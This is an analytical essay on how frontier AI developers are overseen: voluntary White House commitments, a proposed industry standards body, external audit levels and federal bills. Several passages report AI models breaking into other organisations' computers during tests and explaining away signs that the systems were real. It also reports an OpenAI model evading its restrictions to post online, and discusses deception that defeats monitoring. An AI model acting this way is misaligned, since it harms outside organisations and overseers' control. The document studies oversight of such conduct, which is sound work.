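| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The team's size and whether it can stop a release |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | What the auditor examines and when the work ends |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | How soon the controls arrive |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards are |
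| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have a committee of independent directors meet and check compliance | Whether the meeting takes place |

A company can meet the most prominent deadline by signing a contract. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing and that the pledges remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that also calls the accord "nonbinding". Companies face no penalty for missing a date, and the last commitment is only to "aim" for a meeting.

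The deadlines are also in an odd order, because the companies have to hire auditors a month before they need to have any minimum standards for the auditors to check. A good auditor could use that month to learn how the company works, but one that helps write the standards will later be judging its own advice.

Even so, the dates improve on the 2023 commitments. On 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have visibly broken its commitment within a month of making it. That test is crude, but it doesn't depend on the company's own account of how safe its models are. Journalists can also ask what the auditor is allowed to see and when it will report. The choice of auditor has already drawn complaints. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote of a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who would audit the auditors, though Desai's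 firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. He ran the SEC, which supervises self-regulatory bodies, from 2017 to 2020. The task force has no stated power to enforce the timetable, but it can summon the companies' leaders to another meeting, and they may want to show progress by then. This pressure will last only as long as the White House stays interested.

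The next day in Britain, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the companies that agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles" on responsible development, according to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that works on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the principles after King Charles III hosted a meeting in Scotland. Microsoft agreed to them although it had not signed the White House's list of controls.

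### How the schemes differ

| Scheme | Who is behind it | What it does or would do | Government's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | Supports research and shares safety practices | None in running it |
| White House commitments (July 2023) | Seven companies | Promised testing, partly by outsiders | Secured the promises |
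| Supervised body (April 2026) | A proposal in *Lawfare* | Would regulate developers through an industry organisation | Would supervise the organisation |
| Hassabis's plan (July 2026) | Demis Hassabis | Would set up a testing and standards body similar to FINRA | Would depend on how much of FINRA's model the body copied |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (reported September 2026) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Would test models before release | None planned |
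| White House accord (September 2026) | Six companies and the president | Commits each company to controls and an external audit | Negotiated deadlines, with no penalties |
| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Several developers; drafted by the Ditchley Foundation | Sets out ten principles for responsible development | Britain encouraged the pledge |

The Forum is the only industry body among them that has operated for several years, and it has the narrowest job. The schemes that might one day refuse to approve a model are still proposals. The accord is further along than those proposals because six companies have accepted it, but each company will carry it out alone.

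The Straits Times reports that on the day of the signing, Trump also said he was considering a quite different body, a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members. If he appointed the board and gave it legal powers, it would be a government regulator. If the companies chose its members or paid for it, it could become a self-regulatory body with the president's backing. Until he decides how to set it up, it is unclear which of the tests in the earlier sections apply.

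### Who should run such a body?

Supporters of an industry-funded body argue first that experts are scarce. Much of the knowledge needed to test a frontier model is held by people who build them, and they earn far more than a civil servant can. INPO solved the same problem by matching industry pay and borrowing engineers from its members. Supporters also argue that a private body can act faster. An agency that has to publish a draft rule and wait for comments may finish after developers have replaced the model that prompted the rule. A private body can change a test in a week, and its members can pay for new equipment without waiting for Congress.

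This is a good argument for charging the industry and hiring from it. It is a much weaker argument for letting the industry govern the body, since the PCAOB charges audit firms and hires from them without being governed by them. Speed also has a drawback, because a body that can tighten a test in a week can loosen it just as fast, perhaps in the week before a member's big release. One answer would be to let stricter standards take effect at once but require outside approval before the body relaxes any.

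Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission who writes for the Brookings Institution, a think tank, considers self-regulation insufficient. The history of these pledges supports his view. Three years after companies first promised outside testing, the White House still had to get them to commit to a date for hiring auditors, and they face no penalty for missing it. Each company also has rivals that want to release first, so following a voluntary standard puts a careful company at some disadvantage to careless ones, which can decline to sign or sign and do little.

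Defenders of the voluntary approach can reply that the alternative in 2026 is no law at all, rather than a well-designed one. Voluntary standards can also become binding, as the engineers' boiler code did in 46 states. This reply is much stronger if the companies' meetings produce specific tests that a legislature could adopt than if they produce principles. The industry's first draft might also become law because nobody else has written one, so legislators should want people from outside the companies to take part in the drafting.

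Commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, calls for an industry body with built-in government supervision. This would keep the industry's expertise while giving the government final authority. It could also create the threat of government action that, in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, leads a self-regulatory body to enforce more. Developers may benefit too, because competitors that jointly block a rival's AI model risk antitrust suits, and Congress could protect a supervised body from such suits in return for control over its rules.

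The government has more leverage before the body exists, when the companies want its approval and will accept conditions to get it. Once the body has staff, members and a reputation, the companies can threaten to leave a scheme that everyone has come to rely on. But a charter clause providing for supervision is not enough if the agency doesn't use its powers consistently, and the SEC has used its powers over FINRA unevenly. An agency overseeing AI developers would also need staff who can tell a demanding test from an easy one. Such people are scarce, and the industry-funded body was supposed to attract the same ones.

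Writing in *Fortune*, the law professor Stavros Gadinis objects to a regulator that the White House controls. An official who can delay a model worth billions of dollars can quietly reward a friendly company or punish a critical one by asking for more tests. AI developers have close connections to this White House. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave a combined $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times. Google, SpaceX and Meta were among the listed sponsors of an event held on the day of the signing to launch a government AI tool. Because of these connections, a company that lost a decision might suspect that somebody had bought a favour, and the public might distrust an approval, though none of this shows that anybody did.

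The best argument for letting the White House make decisions about individual AI models is that voters can remove a president but not the directors of an AI company. The White House also has intelligence about foreign attacks and weapons that no private tester could see. These are reasons to give the government a role, but the president's own staff don't have to make the decisions. A commission with fixed terms and members from both parties could receive the same intelligence. If it also had to publish its reasons, a developer could see whether its competitors had faced the same tests.

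A company could also set up its own independent panel. *Tying Tech to the Mast* (Nossel, 2026) draws on the author's experience as a member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, to consider what effective AI oversight would require. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, which makes it harder to cut the board's funding after an unwelcome ruling. But the board's rulings bind Meta only on particular posts, and Meta can reject its advice on wider policy. The equivalent for AI would be a panel that could order a developer to fix one bad answer but could only recommend delaying the release of the model that gave it.

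Other critics worry that compulsory oversight would go too far. The Washington Legal Foundation, the conservative group that challenged FINRA's hearing officers in July, argues that staff who can bar a company from doing business hold government power, so someone accountable under the Constitution should appoint them or be able to overrule them. That objection would apply to any private body that AI developers had to join. The courts have so far largely accepted FINRA because the SEC oversees it. They would have less reason to accept the Standards Authority that the three companies reportedly planned if membership were compulsory.

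Supporters of free markets are more comfortable with voluntary pledges. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. Voluntary pledges let customers and investors decide how much an audit is worth, and let companies try different methods while nobody yet knows which tests work. But an AI accident may harm people who never bought anything from the developer, and competition for customers gives the developer too little reason to protect them.

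The market objection applies more strongly to newcomers. Suppose, with invented figures, that testing and membership cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. The large company might welcome the expense, for the reasons Stigler gave. A body could scale its fees to revenue and apply its most expensive tests only to models above a set level of capability, whoever built them. It should also keep incumbents from setting that level alone, since they could make it just low enough to catch the start-ups that worry them.

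More government control makes a compulsory body easier to defend in court but harder for free-market critics to accept. Voluntary membership avoids many of the constitutional problems, but a developer that dislikes a ruling can resign and release its model anyway.

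## Judging whether an AI industry body would punish its members

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body doesn't exist yet, so it has no disciplinary record. The incidents and scores below are on record, but every conclusion about how the body would treat its founders is inferred from their incentives and from what happened in other industries.

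Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the proposed body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers remain unclear. The working group has not decided who can join or whether the body will run tests itself, according to 李's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

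### Whether the founders share the same lapses

Between July and September 2026, all three founders acknowledged that their models had got into other organisations' computer systems during tests. OpenAI was first, on 21 July. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and a fourth in September. *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported Google's case. Meta, which is not a founder, disclosed a similar incident in August. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (CP24, 2026) reports that Meta's testing partner had given the model internet access by mistake.

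Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that all four of its incidents happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside company. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

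None of this broke an industry body's rules, because no such body existed. But it suggests that several developers may have lapses at once, since they train and test their models in similar ways and may hire the same testing firms.

Clusters matter more in a body with three members, because the share who cheat can only be zero, a third, two thirds or one. In the earlier invented example, members began to benefit from cheating once more than 60% of them did it, so two offenders would be enough to pass that threshold in a body of three. The founders would also have trouble judging each other impartially. Suppose one is accused and each of the other two has a 40% chance of hiding a similar lapse. If those chances are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one judge has a reason to be lenient, and a 16% chance that both do. If lapses cluster, the chance that both do is higher.

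*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments by July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders probe its models for weaknesses. Two researchers independently scored each company, using only what that company had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled their disagreements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

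The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy. They averaged 17%, with eleven scoring zero and none getting full marks. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. A company may guard its weights well and have good reasons not to describe how, and some of the signatories largely don't develop models. The scores describe 2024, so they don't measure how well anyone guards its weights now. They do show that none of the three founders had a complete public record of keeping its promises.

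One result favours the three founders. They and the other three members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for everyone else. In the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, by contrast, dirtier firms were more likely to join. The Forum may have helped its members keep their promises, or companies with large safety teams may have both joined the Forum and published more.

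### What an expulsion would do to the budget

Suppose the three founders each pay $30 million a year towards a $90 million budget. Expelling one cuts the budget to $60 million. If salaries and computing already take up $60 million, nothing is left for new investigations. To restore the budget, each remaining founder would have to pay $45 million, 50% more than before.

| Equal funders | Budget lost when one goes | Rise in each remaining funder's dues to restore it |
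|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 17% | 20% |
| 26 | 4% | 4% |

The last row has as many funders as the nuclear operators' body had companies, though those companies didn't pay equal shares.

An extra $15 million would hardly matter to Google. The loss would worry the body's staff much more, because their jobs and equipment depend on the money, and they decide how thoroughly to investigate members. If members paid dues several years in advance and forfeited them on expulsion, most of that worry would go away.

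If the body expelled a member, it could no longer monitor one of the world's leading developers, which could go on releasing models without the body's tests. Money can't make up for that loss. A body with three members will therefore probably avoid expelling anyone, however serious the offence. Penalties that keep the offender in the body would work better, such as publishing a failed test or refusing to approve one model.

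### What a member would have to fear

An industry body can have a penalty and not use it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted". FINRA applied the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities litigation, so it may have an interest in finding fault. Kahn also quotes Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, as saying that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. The AI body would start with less power over its members than FINRA has.

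Penalties from outside the body could be far larger. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes that developers at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a failed test that delayed it by 30 days would cost the developer $300 million, ten times its dues in the example above.

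Failing a voluntary test would do a company little harm, so the test would deter little and there would be little reason to hide the result. The temptation to hide a result would be greatest just after the tests became compulsory, so the rules on publishing results need to be in place before then. According to Kahn, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio asked for a clear path from voluntary to mandatory rules and for independent audits of whether companies meet them. An independent audit would also make it harder for the industry body to keep a failure secret in return for payment.

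### Whether one developer's accident hurts the others

When Meta disclosed its incident, CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described it as the third time in recent weeks that an AI model had improperly accessed another company. Accidents at separate developers had become one story about AI, as happens when companies in an industry share a collective reputation.

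But AI developers share their losses less fully than nuclear operators do. They have no mutual insurer that charges a badly run member more, and a customer who leaves one developer can switch to another. Suppose an accident at one developer costs each rival 50 in new rules and lost trust. If each rival also wins customers worth 20, it still loses 30 and has a reason to prevent the next accident. If it wins customers worth 60, it gains 10. The outcome depends on whether customers blame the company or the technology, and no accident has been large enough to show which they would blame.

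The threat of new rules for everyone also looks weaker than it did in the summer. 李 reports that the draft executive order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three founders to agree on standards among themselves before it stepped in further.

### Whether anyone measures developers in the same way

The two scorers in Wang and colleagues' study initially agreed on 363 of 480 judgements, or about 76%. They attributed much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments, such as a promise to "advance privacy". A company could easily dispute a penalty under rules this vague, so the commitments are a poor model for the new body's code.

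Hassabis proposes something closer to the nuclear inspectors' grades. Every leading model would take the same tests, which the body would update perhaps once a quarter. At first the body would consult the developers when designing the tests. Later it would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass. The proposal is weakest in the early period, because members would be helping to design the tests used to judge them.

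An industry body also can't use a common test to compare models it can't access. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asks whether such a body would have guaranteed access to frontier systems or would depend on each developer's discretion. Testing just before release would also miss some of the most important conduct. The 2026 incidents happened during the developers' own testing, and one of Anthropic's involved an internal research model. A body that examined only models heading for release might have had no reason to examine that one.

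### Who outside the companies would notice

Anyone could study the prices that exposed the Nasdaq dealers, but the equivalent evidence about an AI model is mostly in a large volume of logs that its developer holds. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 records of model activity. The scan missed a batch of records, which Anthropic noticed in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

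The incident went unnoticed for around seven months, even though the company was looking hard for it by the end. It came to light because an outsider was about to read the files. This is one case, but it fits Núñez Errázuriz's argument that outside access makes evidence more likely to get out. Anthropic has since agreed to let METR investigate all four incidents, with access to staff and confidential records.

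Governments can also find problems themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that on 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported an incident from its own tests. A Claude model took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic did not control whether the incident became public.

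#### What resignations add

Concerns about AI companies can also come from their employees. In September 2026, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left OpenAI and called its culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

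People who give up such jobs are probably sincere, and Robinson was well placed to know how the safety reports came about. But a disciplinary body can't open a case on a warning about extinction or a bad company culture. It needs to know which rule somebody broke, when, and with which model. Vitaly Stepanov and his wife helped to expose doping in Russian athletics because she had recordings. The resignations justify looking harder at both companies, but don't show on their own that either one hid a lapse.

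The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. If 50 employees know about a lapse, and each independently has a 1% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is about 40%. If only five know, it is about 5%. A developer that restricts sensitive information to small teams, as good security often requires, therefore makes leaks less likely. Resignations can also reduce the chance, because employees who leave may bring out a warning but won't be there to notice the next problem. In October, Bengio urged safety-minded staff at the leading companies to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

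### The case against expecting shielding

The companies' own disclosures count in their favour. Anthropic published its incidents, encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews, and later corrected an explanation that had been too favourable to its models. The Press Complaints Commission took no comparable steps over phone hacking.

Still, Anthropic notified the organisations affected by these incidents, and any of them could have gone public. Keeping quiet would have been risky, so the disclosures are weaker evidence of what a developer does when nobody outside could find out. Better evidence comes from an OpenAI blog post described by Kahn. OpenAI reported that an unreleased model had got around its restrictions in internal use, including once to post a result online. It said it had paused the model and built new safeguards. Kahn mentions no outside victim, so OpenAI could perhaps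 have said nothing.

The three founders are also fierce competitors, so each has a reason to expose the others. They can test each other's released models, which gives them more evidence than most rivals have. But they can't see each other's internal tests, and after the summer of 2026 none of them could accuse another of letting a model escape without inviting the same accusation.

Not all the founders want to be their own final judge. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that could block a model's release from its first day. The working group is also considering well-known outsiders to run the new body. 李 names the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden, though the group may not have approached everyone on its list. Members would find it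 hard to bully a famous chair, because the chair's resignation would make headlines. The list also includes METR's founder, Beth Barnes, as a possible scientific adviser, but Barnes would have to stand aside from any case that METR was investigating.

The evidence suggests that the body would deal fairly openly with incidents that harmed outsiders. It would probably be more lenient about lapses that only the developer could see, such as a skipped test or weak protection of model weights, especially if two founders had the same problem. Adding members, guaranteeing access to records and ending the founders' control of the budget would each make such leniency less likely.

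### What the rules would do to newcomers

Hassabis's plan would apply to "Frontier-class" models, those that reach set scores on benchmarks chosen by the body. This threshold determines which developers count as frontier labs, which models the body reviews and, once the tests are compulsory, which releases it can delay. All models that reach it would face the same tests, regardless of their country of origin or whether the developer published the weights. Models below the threshold would be exempt, including those from start-ups and universities.

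The exemption answers the objection for most start-ups. The burden would fall on the few challengers strong enough to cross the threshold, whom the founders have most reason to slow down. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. A review can also take more time from a challenger than from a founder. If a newcomer's model will lead the market for six months before others catch up, a 30-day delay uses up a sixth of that lead, and the newcomer may have no older product to bring in revenue during the delay.

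The body would also update the threshold as models improved. If the threshold rose from 80 points on some benchmark this year to 90 next year, a model scoring 85 would need a review this year but not next year, although it would be just as capable of helping someone attack a computer network. Raising the threshold to keep pace with the best models would spare newcomers a review. Fixing it at a dangerous level of ability would protect the public better, but more newcomers would need a review every year. Hassabis doesn't say in his essay how the body should choose.

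Hassabis expects developers to work with the body on serious flaws discovered after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can fix or withdraw it, but open-weight developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run, can't recall the copies people already have. That is a fair reason to test open-weight models more carefully before release, but companies selling closed models could also use it to keep free competitors out.

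Hassabis would therefore give open-source representatives seats on the board. The founders may not. 李 reports that the founders don't expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers, and that some people in the industry fear those developers will have little say in standards that may later bind them. Leaving them out also weakens discipline inside the body. Kahn reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equals the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A founder facing an unwelcome ruling could argue that obeying it would only send customers to Moonshot, which would be outside the rules.

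## Auditing AI developers and the government powers behind the audit

The six companies that signed the White House accord have until 31 December 2026 to hire an external auditor, and each can decide what the auditor examines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had already set out a much fuller plan in January, describing what an audit of an AI developer should cover and how much confidence it can give. Its authors come from more than two dozen organisations, some of which assess AI models themselves and could gain from a bigger market for audits.

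### What the auditor would verify

The auditor would check whether a company's safety and security claims are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and good industry practice. Both tasks require information that the public can't see. The audit would cover deliberate misuse of models, unintended harmful behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

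Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an accurate report on one model can still mislead. A developer may run internal research models with wider permissions than its public product. It may also give the model a new tool after passing an audit, or secure its public service well while leaving the model's weights poorly protected.

Their plan has four levels of assurance:

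| Level | Time and rough cost | What the auditor gets | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Use of several versions of one model, with safety filters on and off; a few internal documents | Anything the company conceals; gaps between its documents and its practice |
| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the workings of several models; samples of logs; records of incidents and release decisions; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
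| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; inspections at short notice; several independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

The costs are loose estimates. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for every frontier developer and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced. In January they thought only the first was achievable, but expected the second to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth late that year, if investment began soon.

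At the first two levels, the auditor assumes the company isn't actively lying. Audits at both levels can catch carelessness, and a second-level audit can also catch a company that reports only its most favourable test results. Neither is likely to expose a company that deliberately hides a lapse.

Samples can also miss rare events. Anthropic's first scan of about 141,000 records found three incidents. If each incident was in a single record, an auditor who read 1,000 records at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Auditors therefore need to be able to search complete logs with their own software.

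### Independence under the plan and under the accord

Under the January plan, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose theirs. People moving between developers and audit firms would have to wait before starting the new job. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing, and their pay could not depend on the audit's result.

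An audit firm should also avoid earning too much from one client. In other industries the limit is typically 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. A firm that audited all six signatories for equal fees and did no other work would get nearly 17% from each, exceeding both limits. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

The plan is weaker on who pays the auditor. It requires payment from someone other than the developer only at the third level and above. At the levels a developer can buy today, it can still pay its auditor directly, although the plan warns that this can turn audits into rubber stamps. The plan calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026 but doesn't recommend one, because there is little evidence on which works best.

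The accord has no such rules. Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, points out that it doesn't define who may do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to examine very little and write a favourable report, which customers might take as approval of the whole system.

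Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and independent reviews of assessors' work, with accreditation where appropriate. Such rules would probably bring business to Schellman, and could also shut out small research groups that know the models better than a general assessment firm does. But Desai is right about the gap, and a developer could use it without breaking the accord.

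### Adapting the audit rules to AI

#### Assigning auditors when few are qualified

Random assignment, one of the changes in the Gujarat experiment, requires a pool of auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. If only four organisations are qualified and two have ties to the developer, only two are left to choose from, and the developer can seek favour with both in advance.

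One answer is to assign only a lead auditor, who hires specialists in fields such as biology or computer security and takes responsibility for the whole report. Universities could supply some of these specialists. Former employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks without leading the audit.

Another option is for the government to do the first audits itself. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that officials must start because no private market for independent assessments exists yet. They could gradually hand the work over to private firms they approve. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that with roughly five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, partly because they doubt that governments alone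 would have enough expertise and agility.

Because there are so few companies to examine, starting with the government seems the better choice, provided it hires enough people. The American testing office is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a rule requiring assessment before release would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

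#### Pooling the fees

Funding the audits is a smaller obstacle than staffing them. If six developers each needed a $5 million audit every year, a common fund would have to raise $30 million a year. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue would contribute 0.025% of it.

Who controls the fund matters more. If it belonged to the Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning, those companies would still be choosing and paying their own auditors through another organisation. A regulator could run it instead. Brundage and colleagues also see promise in having insurers pay, because an insurer loses money when an audit underestimates a risk. But some insurers are excluding AI harms from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to look for dangers it doesn't cover.

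#### Repeating tests on a model that keeps changing

Between an audit and its back-check, an AI developer could change the model, its safety filters or the tools it can use, and then blame the change for any difference in the results. The developer should therefore have to keep a working copy of exactly what the auditor tested.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the auditor got past a safeguard twice in 1,000 attempts. If a second tester succeeded five times in another 1,000, chance could easily explain the difference, but if the second tester succeeded 30 times, the auditor probably did the work badly or misreported it.

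A government institute could do these checks without competing for the auditor's clients. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year when Brundage and colleagues wrote their paper, while CAISI had far less. The KPMG leak showed why neither the auditor nor the developer should learn in advance which tests the institute will repeat.

An honest audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-moving matters such as management once or twice a year, and models after a release or a serious incident. Software would monitor daily changes, and an audit conclusion would lapse when the facts behind it changed. According to Desai, the accountants' association that once ran the profession's peer reviews now works with AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, to offer an assessment with new tests every quarter.

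In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI models in use and found that commercial technology for 15 of them was already deployed. But that finding assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Automated monitoring can therefore help an honest developer keep its audit current, but it can't yet replace surprise checks on a dishonest one.

#### Protecting secrets without hiding the report

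Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because a stolen model or a detailed account of its weaknesses could help an attacker. Auditors could work at the company's offices on monitored computers, and only a few of them could be allowed to see the most sensitive material. A secure computing environment could also keep the auditor from copying the model and the developer from seeing the tests. OpenMined has tried this technology with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

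Secrecy is a weaker argument for keeping the findings inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and "in some cases" to regulators. The company could publish a summary, and the auditor would confirm that it is fair. This gives the company too much control, so an agency that can store secrets should receive every full report, and the auditor should write the public summary.

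#### Protecting the auditor

A developer could sue over an honest report that hurt its sales, and most auditors have far less money for lawyers. Brundage and colleagues propose a legal safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. It should be narrow enough that somebody remains liable if the audited model harms people. Even before such a law exists, developers could promise not to retaliate against auditors.

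Even with a safe harbour, an auditor may soften a report for fear of losing access to the developer's next model. Having an agency assign auditors would help, as long as the developer has to admit whoever the agency sends.

### What outsiders had examined by December 2026

As of January 2026, the best outside assessments had reached only the first level of the plan. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested some models before release and found problems that developers then fixed, though governments publish little about this work. METR published an assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, using private information from OpenAI about what it expected later models to do. METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might sabotage people's work. Other outsiders criticised drafts of OpenAI's risk assessment for gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published.

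Google DeepMind had also used outside testers but made fewer details public, and Meta and xAI had used them less consistently. Some developers hired firms for ordinary computer security audits, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

Philanthropists and developers funded most private assessment organisations. Contracts were mostly confidential, and some developers didn't even name their evaluators, so the public usually couldn't tell who had paid for a particular assessment or what the developer had kept out of it. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with testers.

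Outsiders gained deeper access to AI developers during 2026. Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate its four test incidents. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and OpenAI extended the monitoring in response. Both developers allowed this access voluntarily, so these cases show that deep access is practical, but not that a reluctant company would grant it.

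### What Washington can already do

American officials can already penalise an AI developer severely, but they haven't tied that power to an audit.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked developers for early access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asked for a month of access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

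Since June, developers have had reason to believe that the government will act. But unlike the self-regulatory body in the model by DeMarzo and colleagues, they can't tell what would satisfy the government, because its framework for reviewing AI models is confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Auditors can't test a model against an unpublished standard, and a developer that loses access to its market can't tell whether the reason was a failed test or the administration's disfavour.

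The White House task force is also building a system for developers to report hacks, breaches and other incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its leaders as warning that "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action" would not be tolerated. They discussed no new laws or rules at their first official meeting. They have until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI, so they have time to decide whether auditors must also report to them.

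### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
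| Who would test models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Control over release | The government could block a dangerous model, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | A developer would need approval for each release | Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block them |

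Under the first two bills, much depends on who chooses and pays the verifiers. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that supports the FRONTIER Act, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement on Capitol Releases. Competition could lower costs and improve methods. But if developers pick the verifier, competition also rewards leniency, as it did in Gujarat before the reform. Freedman wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, which would help only if people discover dangerous mistakes soon enough to trace them to a verifier.

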